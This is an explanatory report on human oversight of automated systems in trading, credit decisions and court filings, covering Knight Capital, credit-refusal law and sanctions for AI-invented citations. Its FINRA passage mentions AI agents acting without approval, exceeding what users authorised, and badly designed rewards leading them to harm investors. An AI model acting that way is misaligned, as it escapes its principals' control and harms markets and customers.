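In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, compared banks' use of AI to the history of electronic trading, in which software first gave traders information, then assisted them, and finally traded for them (*Hsu*, ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Trading firms therefore had to work out years ago how to control software that trades faster than a person can approve each trade.

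The main US rule is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Before then, some brokers let customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. The rule requires a broker with access to a market to have controls that block an order before it is sent if it would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size is outside set bounds, or if it looks like a duplicate.

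These are hard stops, and software applies them. People choose the limits in advance, which they can do without seeing a single order.

The broker must keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, because a customer could otherwise loosen the limits on its own trading. As a narrow exception, the broker can allocate some regulatory checks to a customer that is also a registered broker. The broker must also review the controls at least once a year and document the review, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

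### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes, according to an SEC order of October 2013. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule.

Knight's order router split large "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on another part of the program to count completed trades and signal when a parent order was filled. Knight moved that part in 2005 and never retested Power Peg.

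In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them as they arrived. When the market opened at 9.30, seven servers worked properly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders had been filled.

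While trying to find the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so the flag now activated it there too, which made the problem worse.

The router had received only 212 parent orders but produced more than four million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second. The trades covered more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had also sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares.

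Senior staff at Knight watched positions build up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the firm had not linked that limit to any automatic control. The monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise automatic alarms about the firm's exposure, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no adequate procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system, so its technicians tried to diagnose the fault during live trading.

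A simple limit on positions would have greatly reduced the loss, even if nobody had identified the faulty server or understood Power Peg. If the positions grew at a steady rate, they grew by nearly $150 million a minute, so a block on new orders once unintended positions reached $100 million would have taken effect in about 40 seconds. If losses also grew steadily, the block would have limited them to around $7 million.

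The SEC fined Knight $12 million and required it to hire an independent consultant. The chief executive's annual certification had not exposed the missing limit. The SEC found the certification defective because it confirmed only that Knight had processes for establishing and testing controls, not that the controls met the rule.

### The EU's kill switch and trading records

The EU's rules on algorithmic trading, in force since January 2018, explicitly require firms to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders, at any or all trading venues. The American rule requires blocks but does not mention a kill switch. Cancelling unexecuted orders would not have been enough for Knight, though, because so many of its orders became trades almost at once that the firm needed to stop new ones.

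Another EU control is better suited to that failure. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff turns it back on. That person decides whether trading should resume rather than judging each order. Firms must also monitor their trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of the event.

Before a firm deploys or substantially updates an algorithm, a person chosen by senior management must authorise it. The firm must record when it made each material change, who made it, who approved it and what it involved. High-frequency traders must also keep time-sequenced records of all their orders, including cancelled ones, for five years. A record of who approved the change might still not have revealed Knight's missing installation, since the approved code was not the problem. A check that all eight servers were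 running that code would have been more useful.

### FINRA on AI agents

FINRA, the industry body that oversees American brokers under the SEC, warned about AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. It said that agents may act without human approval, go beyond what the user intended or authorised, and work through so many steps that the outcome is hard to trace. It added that a general-purpose agent may lack the specialist knowledge a task requires, and that a badly designed reward could lead an agent to harm investors or markets.

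FINRA suggests that firms consider where a person should be in the loop, monitor what AI agents can access, track their actions and decisions, and restrict what they can do. It does not set a review threshold or require a person to approve every action. Its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so a broker remains responsible for supervising work it hands to an AI agent.

The market access rule's limits apply to share orders sent through a broker, whether a trader, an old program or an AI agent created them. This is an advantage over model validation, which depends on knowing the model. The bank in the earlier example could similarly cap the total value of payments its agent may release in an hour. The cap would limit the loss from a faulty agent, but it would not catch one that told customers the wrong fee.

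Firm-level limits also offer little protection when many firms make the same trade. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November 2026 that reliance on AI models could lead to herd-like trading and that self-learning algorithms could manipulate markets, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Each firm could stay within its own limits while the firms' combined selling drove prices down. US exchanges have a separate safeguard against a general collapse. During most of the trading day, they pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%.

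## Credit refusals: the right to reasons and the right to a human

Even after a bank has validated its credit model, it has duties to each applicant it refuses, and these depend on the country. An American lender must give the applicant specific reasons, but no person ever has to look at the application. The European Union restricts significant decisions that software makes alone. Where it allows them, the applicant can usually ask for a person to intervene.

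### The American notice

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law from the 1970s, bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal. Reasons make discrimination harder to hide and help applicants correct errors or improve their chances next time. The details are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now writes.

A refusal is an "adverse action", and the lender must send the applicant a notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application, meaning one with all the information the lender normally considers. The notice must either state the reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. If she has to ask, she has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to reply.

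A lender must give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. It can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the lender needn't give a set number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender must name the factors it actually used, such as "age of automobile" in the commentary's example, even if the applicant can't see how they relate to repaying a loan.

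The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can often guess whether she had too much or too little of something, but she won't learn how far off she was or what would have been enough.

Under Regulation B, if a scoring system refuses an application, the lender's reasons must come from the factors the system scored. If the application passes the scoring and an employee then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the employee reviewed. Some lenders send borderline scores to an employee, and the reasons for a refusal at that point must come from both the scored factors and the employee's review. If a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. The regulation never requires a lender to involve a person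 in the decision.

If the lender used a credit report, a second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires it to disclose the credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. The CFPB warns that this list doesn't satisfy the ECOA, because the factors that lowered a credit bureau's score may not be the lender's reasons for refusing. An applicant can therefore receive a list of score factors and a different list of reasons for the same refusal.

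For consumer credit, the lender must keep the application, the information used to evaluate it, and the notice for 25 months after notifying the applicant. This duty applies even if the applicant withdraws the application. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* notes that it also applies if she never answers a request for missing information. An examiner can use these records to compare the stated reasons with the applicant's data. But Regulation B doesn't expressly mention the model version, and without it nobody could reliably recompute the score two years later.

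### Finding the reasons in a scorecard

A traditional credit scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. Suppose a lender scores four factors and requires 185 points to pass. An applicant gets 140, so the lender refuses her.

The commentary describes one acceptable way to choose the reasons. The lender takes applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, works out their average points on each factor, and finds where the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. In this example, those who narrowly passed averaged 188 points in total.

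| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use (share of her limits in use) | 15 | 45 | 30 | 1 |
| Age of credit file | 20 | 30 | 10 | 2 |
| Payment history | 80 | 85 | 5 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 28 | 3 | 4 |

Credit use is the first reason and age of file is the second. Together they account for 40 of the 48 points that separate her from the average applicant who just passed, so a lender could reasonably give only those two. Payment history comes third, even though it earned her by far the most points. A lender that listed her lowest scores would wrongly put recent inquiries ahead of payment history.

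The commentary also allows a lender to compare her with all applicants instead of those who just passed. If all applicants averaged 50 on credit use, 60 on age of file, 30 on inquiries and 90 on payment history, her gaps would be 35, 40, 5 and 10, and age of file would become the first reason. Two lenders with the same scorecard could therefore list her reasons in different orders, and both would comply.

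Neither list shows her how to pass. If she raised her credit use and age of file to the averages of those who just passed, she would have 180 points, still five short. She can also only make her credit file older by waiting.

### Models whose inputs interact

The scorecard method works because each factor adds its points regardless of the others. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one input depends on another. High credit use might matter little for someone with a 20-year credit history but a lot for someone with a one-year history.

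Suppose a model starts every applicant at 200 points and passes those who end with at least 150. High credit use alone subtracts 10 points, as does a new file alone, but the two together subtract 60. A missed payment always subtracts 35. An applicant with all three loses 95 points and ends with 105.

One way to rank the reasons is to change each fact separately and see how much the score improves. If her credit use were low, she would lose only 10 points for the new file and 35 for the missed payment, so her score would rise by 50 points. An older file would also raise it by 50, and having no missed payment would raise it by 35, so the missed payment ranks last.

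SHAP, a technique that estimates how much each input contributed, gives a different ranking. It adds the facts one at a time in every possible order and averages the effect of each. High credit use lowers the score by 10 points if it is added before the new file and by 50 if it is added after, so its average effect is 30 points. The new file also averages 30, and the missed payment averages 35, so the missed payment is now the first reason.

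Both calculations are correct. SHAP divides the 95 points she lost among the factors, while changing one factor at a time shows whether that change would have got her the loan. Without the missed payment, she would score 140 and still fail. With either lower credit use or an older file, she would score 155 and pass. A notice that gave only the missed payment would name the largest SHAP contribution, but fixing that alone wouldn't get her the loan.

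Real models may have hundreds of inputs, many of them related. Someone who pays down a card may change several inputs at once, including her total debt and her credit use. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the two scorecard methods, but the lender can't make that comparison directly if its model doesn't assign separate points to each factor. The lender still has to give accurate reasons, and to choose and defend a method of finding them.

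### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB addressed this problem in two circulars, which explain how it interprets the law. Under the first, from 2022, a lender using complex algorithms could not use the excuse that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand", as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault. Under the second, from 2023, a lender could not tick the nearest item on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if that item didn't accurately describe the real reason. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped would have to give a more specific reason than "purchasing history".

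CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and there was no sign by early December 2026 that it had reinstated either. They were among 67 documents withdrawn by CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), which bases the withdrawal on a general policy against issuing guidance and doesn't dispute what the documents said. America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the agency as saying that the withdrawal was "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

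Despite the withdrawal, the ECOA, Regulation B and the official commentary still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and none of them has an exception for complicated models. A refused applicant can still sue under the Act. But lenders and applicants no longer have a clear statement of how the CFPB would apply those rules to a machine-learning model, so lenders are under less pressure to comply.

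The CFPB then changed Regulation B itself. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) reports that the agency finalised the rule on 22 April 2026 after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. The rule, in force since 21 July, removes the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special credit programmes run for profit. None of these changes concerns the notice or its reasons.

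Disparate impact still matters here because it covers harm that the reasons given to individual applicants can't reveal. The NCLC (National Consumer Law Center) describes it as liability for practices that look neutral but disadvantage people in a protected group. Suppose a model refuses 40% of applicants from one ethnic group and 20% from another without using ethnicity as an input. Every refused applicant could receive an accurate notice, but someone would have to compare results across the groups to find the difference. The CFPB now takes the view that the ECOA doesn't make a lender liable for such a difference by itself. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may disagree.

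### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. It applies when three conditions are all met: there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

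Although the article is worded as a right, the EU's highest court treats it as a prohibition, so a lender can breach it even if the applicant doesn't object. A lender may automate the decision only if doing so is necessary to enter into or perform a contract with the applicant, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the applicant has explicitly consented. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

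A lender that relies on the contract or on consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Human review happens only on request, so the software can still refuse every applicant immediately. Even so, the protection is stronger than in the United States, where a refused applicant can ask the lender to reconsider but has no general right to a human decision.

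The contract exception depends on what "necessary" means. Banks lent money for a long time without software, so it may not be necessary even if it is cheaper and faster than a loan officer. In November 2025, as part of a wider package of changes to the GDPR, the European Commission proposed to let companies use the exception even when a person could have made the decision. Member state governments agreed a negotiating position on the package in October 2026, but The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies unchanged.

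### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

A bank could try to avoid Article 22 by buying a score from a credit agency and having an employee sign the refusal. The agency would argue that it only supplied information, and the bank would argue that a person made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this arrangement in December 2023.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her her credit score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

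In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision where a lender "draws strongly" on the score. It found that all three conditions were met. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's calculation was plainly automated. The court also concluded that the score affected OQ significantly, relying on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse credit "in almost all cases".

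The court supported this reading by arguing that the alternative would leave applicants with no one to explain the score. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its logic. The bank would have to, but generally couldn't, because SCHUFA hadn't disclosed it. After the ruling, SCHUFA needs one of the three exceptions before it may calculate such a score. The German court had serious doubts that German law supplied one, because the relevant statute regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

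The ruling makes it harder to get around the law through nominal review, because the score can still count as the decision when an employee signs the refusal. But the court gave no figure for how heavily a bank must rely on the score. The ruling almost certainly applies to a bank that refuses 990 out of 1,000 applicants with low scores, but probably not to one that refuses only 600 because it also considers savings and job history.

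A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, like the Spanish police's 95% agreement with VioGén, because careful review could produce it too. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the court relied heavily on the German court's description of what banks do. Different findings about another bank could change the result.

This is awkward for the agency, because its legal duties depend on how its customers behave. The same score could be a decision when it goes to one bank and only information when it goes to another. The right to a human is also awkward, because the agency's employees can correct the score but can't grant the loan, while the bank's employees can grant the loan but may not know how the agency calculated the score.

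### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

A second case concerned what the agency has to explain. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

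An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the applicant should receive the data used about her, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. The expert also wanted her to see a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gives her a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell from it which of her data the company used. A complicated formula on its own isn't enough. Neither is a detailed description of every step, because few people could use one to contest a decision. The company must explain the system even if it is complex. The CFPB said something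 similar in a 2022 circular that has since been withdrawn.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The applicant in the scorecard example needed 45 more points, so she would have passed with 60 points for credit use instead of 15. The lender could tell her, for example, that she would have passed if she had been using 20% of her credit limits instead of 90%. An American notice could lawfully list just "credit use" and "age of credit file".

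A counterfactual is easier to act on, but the applicant can't easily tell whether it is true. CK had reason to doubt her explanation only because it contradicted the refusal. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's full list, but it held that if the company's real assessment differed from the one it had shown her, the company must explain how it reached the real one. She can also inspect her personal data under a separate right of access.

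Dun & Bradstreet had argued that trade secrets protected its method. The court ruled that a company which believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court. That body then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the court found that rule incompatible with the GDPR.

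This procedure allows an expert to check the real formula without publishing it, but it is slow. In a dispute over a €10 phone contract, CK won a final Austrian decision in October 2019, and the European ruling that explained what that decision required came more than five years later. Most people would have given up, so the ruling's practical effect will depend largely on whether companies now give adequate explanations without a lawsuit.

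### The EU AI Act: logs, oversight and a wider right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk. As the leasing association Leaseurope notes, the Act makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud, so the payment-blocking model in the previous section would fall outside this category.

The maker of a credit-scoring system must design it to log events automatically, and both the maker and the lender must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Banks keep them with the records that financial law already requires. The maker must also design the system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The lender must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

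None of this requires a person to approve each refusal. A lender could meet the oversight duty with trained staff who monitor the system and can intervene. The GDPR would still determine whether a refusal may be fully automated. Logs must be kept for at least six months, much less than the 25 months for which American lenders must keep applications, although the logs should show more about what the system did.

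These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. A system already on the market by then is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender could therefore keep using an older model without taking on the new duties, though it might disagree with a regulator about whether retraining the model on new data counts as a significant change.

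Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation. A person adversely affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output can ask the lender what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* lists credit scoring among the uses this right covers. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, it applies even when the decision isn't solely automated, so it would help an applicant whose loan officer refused her after considering a score along with other evidence.

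It is less clear whether she can use this right yet. The postponement doesn't mention Article 86, so under the general rule in Holistic AI's *Article 113* the right has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk don't start until December 2027, and the exemption for older systems refers to the whole Act. A lender therefore has a good argument that the right has no practical effect for credit scoring before December 2027. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

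### The United Kingdom, California and Colorado

The United Kingdom has dropped most of the prohibition but still requires lenders to offer human review on request. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the "allow-with-safeguards" change described earlier, a lender no longer needs one of Article 22's three exceptions to automate a credit decision. It can usually rely on an ordinary ground for using personal data, such as its legitimate interests, unless it uses sensitive data.

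The change makes only a modest practical difference to a typical loan refusal, because many lenders already relied on the contract exception and offered review on request. It may matter more for credit agencies. British courts can take the SCHUFA ruling into account but don't have to follow it, so an agency can more easily argue that its score is only information for the bank.

California's privacy regulations also cover automated lending decisions. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses software to replace or substantially replace human judgement in these decisions must notify people in advance, explain its use of the software on request, and let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a qualified person who can overturn the decision. But the state's privacy law exempts personal information that financial companies handle under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley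 Act, a federal privacy law, so these rules probably won't apply to most ordinary loan applications.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in 2026 replaced it with a narrower one due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the main protections for people who receive an adverse decision: an explanation, a chance to correct wrong data, and an opportunity to ask for human review, though not in every case. A refused borrower covered by the law would have something close to the European right to a human, in addition to the reasons that federal law already guarantees.

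## Court filings: the lawyer who signs must check

Courts did not need a new rule to require human review of AI drafts, because someone already had to sign each document and answer for its contents. European lenders, by contrast, must offer refused borrowers human review because legislators wrote rules for automated decisions. A lawyer may draft with any tool but must check every filing before submitting it, and a record of accurate work does not end this duty.

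### Rule 11 and the duties behind it

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer to sign every motion, brief or other paper. A party without a lawyer must sign personally. Whoever presents the paper certifies that, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", they believe its legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. They also certify that its factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will after further investigation. Anyone who presents a brief that relies on an invented case breaks this promise, whether a person or an AI tool wrote the brief.

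The judge can sanction the lawyer and normally holds the firm jointly responsible. An opponent who finds an invented case must send the lawyer the motion for sanctions and wait 21 days before filing it. The lawyer can avoid the motion by withdrawing the document in that time. A judge can act without waiting.

Lawyers also owe professional duties under state rules, which mostly follow a model by the American Bar Association (ABA). They must have the skill and preparation that the work needs (competence). They must not knowingly make false statements to a court, and must correct any they made earlier (candour). Senior lawyers must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that junior lawyers and other assistants meet the same standards (supervision).

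The ABA applied these duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which is advisory. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who wants summaries of many long contracts could test the tool on a smaller set, compare those summaries with the contracts, and then rely on the tool for the rest without reading every page. Brainstorming may need even less checking. But before filing anything in court, the lawyer must review the output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any errors.

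The stricter rule for filings makes sense because one invented case can discredit a whole brief. If a tool invents 1% of its citations, a brief with 60 of them has a 45% chance of containing at least one fake. Tools built for lawyers reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools designed to retrieve real documents still gave false answers 17–33% of the time. Current tools are probably better.

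### Mata v. Avianca and the count of invented citations

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a passenger sued an airline over an injury. One of his lawyers researched a brief with ChatGPT, and a colleague signed it without reading the cases. At least six of the cited cases did not exist. When challenged, the lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge punished them for continuing to defend the fake cases as well as for the original error.

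Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept a public database of such cases since 2025. It held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). It mainly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. The true number of incidents is higher, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026), because many fabrications go unnoticed, judges do not always mention those they notice, and most decisions come from state trial courts, which rarely publish them where researchers can search.

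The database also doesn't show how often lawyers make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Most entries involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British collection of 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed incidents, provisionally attributes 64% to people without lawyers and 18% to lawyers or their teams. The rest are mixed or unclear.

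Charlotin's quarterly figures fell from 462 at the start of 2026 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He mostly credits better AI tools and does not consider invented citations a major problem. But the decline may be overstated. He had counted just over 1,200 cases by early April, according to KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026), and has since added about 1,100. Only 928 cases belong to the last three quarters, so up to 200 or so of the additions were probably older decisions that he found late. If he finds as many from recent months, much of the decline could disappear.

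### One brief, several partners and no check

An Illinois case from December 2025 shows how a false citation can get past several experienced lawyers. After a trial, a partner with eleven years' experience used ChatGPT to write part of the defence's brief. She told the court she knew AI could hallucinate but had not understood it could invent cases. She also knew other partners would review her work.

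They did review the brief. Its author was relying on a later check of the cases, but lead counsel said he did not consider that part of his final review. According to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the firm had once required its IT department and leadership to approve any use of AI in briefs. By the time of this brief, it only required the lawyer using AI to review the output "meticulously". The firm, which had about 440 lawyers, had therefore replaced approval by others with review by the person most likely to trust the draft.

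The opposing lawyers found the invented case. Lead counsel replied that it was one of 58 citations. But the opposing lawyers then found fourteen places where the cited cases did not support what the defence said about them, and more AI errors in two earlier filings. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the author $10,000.

A partner who looked up only ten of the 58 citations, chosen at random, would have had an 83% chance of missing the invented case. Reading those ten cases, rather than just confirming that they existed, would have given the partner about a 95% chance of finding at least one of the fourteen errors. This assumes that all fourteen were in that brief and that each concerned a different case.

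The timing of the check also matters. In two cases, someone had worked carefully on an earlier version of a filing, but nobody properly checked the version that went to court. Lawyers at a Maryland firm researched real cases in Westlaw, a legal database, and then had an AI system edit their briefs, which introduced errors into the quotations (*As AI hallucinations hit court filings*, The Daily Record, 2026). In Louisiana, a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft, but the lawyer asked the chatbot Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reviewing it (*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, The Straits Times, 2026).

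Looking up citations also doesn't verify facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, a defence lawyer gave ChatGPT a transcript to summarise and filed a brief containing testimony from witnesses who did not exist. The state's Supreme Court held him in contempt and fined him $5,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Lawyer fined $5,000 after filing ChatGPT-made fake testimony in murder case* (2026). Someone would have had to compare the brief with the trial record to catch that error.

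### Heavier sanctions

Penalties have grown well beyond the $5,000 in *Mata*. In March 2026 a federal court ordered a lawyer in Oregon to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs, which KIOS describes as a possible record. Oregon's state Court of Appeals has charged lawyers $500 for each false citation and $1,000 for each false quotation or misstatement of law. A brief with at least 15 false citations and nine false quotations would have cost the lawyer $16,500, but the court capped the fine at $10,000, partly because he had reportedly introduced new office procedures (Law & Crime's *Court gives attorney record fine for error-filled brief 'fabricated' by AI*).

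Unchecked citations can also hurt the client. In *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a trademark case in New York, 14 of the 60 cases in a defence lawyer's brief did not exist. His response to the judge's questions contained another false citation, and so did his next brief. He had put the first brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. In February 2026 Judge Katherine Polk Failla entered default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits. In October she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

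Because the judge had raised the issue herself, she had to find bad faith before she could sanction the lawyer. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) explains that she found it because he knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the citations were probably false. A lawyer who made one careless mistake and corrected it promptly would be much harder to sanction in this way.

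Courts have also suspended lawyers. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended two immigration lawyers from practice before it for six months and fined each $2,500. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026) reports that they had not checked citations from unlicensed brief writers and had repeatedly denied that AI could be responsible. The immigration appeals board then suspended one of them from its own courts. In November the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer for dishonesty about four invented cases and for other violations, such as neglecting clients (Court News Ohio, *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations*, 2026).

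Admitting errors promptly can reduce the penalty. A Delaware judge found in November that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief, but fined only two. The third, the local counsel, had received the brief at the last minute and still took responsibility for its errors (Keckley, 2026, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*).

### The High Court's ruling in Ayinde

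English courts reach a similar result through lawyers' professional duties. In June 2025 the High Court ruled on two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man cited five cases that did not exist. She also wrote that a council had to house him while it reviewed his case, although the statute says only that it "may". In the other, a solicitor relied on legal research by his own client, and 18 of the 45 authorities did not exist.

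In *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. The court also expects heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent misuse, and will ask in future cases whether they did.

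The court said a public reprimand alone would rarely be enough. A judge can make the lawyer pay wasted costs, refer the lawyer to a regulator or start contempt proceedings, which can lead to two years in prison. A lawyer is in contempt only if they knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true, so carelessness is not enough. The barrister's conduct met the threshold for contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to start them, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her supervision (Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI*). The law centre had not made a practice of checking the cases its barristers cited.

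The problem continued after the ruling, even at large firms. A London court criticised Pinsent Masons in May 2026 over false submissions based on AI, according to Legal Cheek's *AI law firm wins court case in UK first* (2026).

### Certificates, disclosure and proof

Some American judges want a certificate about AI use as well as a signature. In 2023 Judge Brantley Starr in Texas began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person had checked the AI's text against a traditional legal source. The federal appeals court covering Texas proposed a similar certificate for its own cases but dropped the idea in 2024. By contrast, the Supreme Court of Illinois adopted a policy, effective January 2025, that lawyers should not have to disclose AI use in their pleadings.

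Supporters of disclosure say it tells courts which briefs need a second look. The legal journalist Joe Patrice told KIOS that labels will soon be useless, because AI is becoming part of almost all legal software and lawyers would have to label everything. A label on every brief would not help a judge choose which ones to check, and a lawyer who misreads a real case can do as much damage as a chatbot.

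Florida's newer rule avoids this problem by requiring filings to include a verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate, according to UNC Law Library. But a lawyer can still sign a verification that is wrong. The State Bar of California alleges that a lawyer in a Los Angeles trademark case did not disclose his use of AI, although a judge's order required it. After the court questioned his citations, he wrote that he had "independently verified" the brief, and later admitted that he could not confirm one case existed (Los Angeles Times' *Attorneys used AI to write court filings, cited fake legal decisions* (2026)). The State Bar Court has not ruled on the charges.

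Copies of the cited cases from an established database are better evidence than a certificate because the judge can inspect them, but they don't prove that the lawyer read the cases. Rule 11 doesn't require lawyers to keep a log of their prompts or checks, so judges usually reconstruct what happened by questioning the lawyers afterwards.

### Judges who used AI

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew orders containing AI-generated errors. In New Jersey, an intern working for Judge Julien Neals had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. The resulting decision attributed invented quotations to real cases. In Mississippi, a law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate had used the AI search tool Perplexity to help draft an order that paused a state law on diversity programmes. The order named people who were not parties and misquoted the law. Both judges later told a US senator that the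 drafts had gone out before their usual review.

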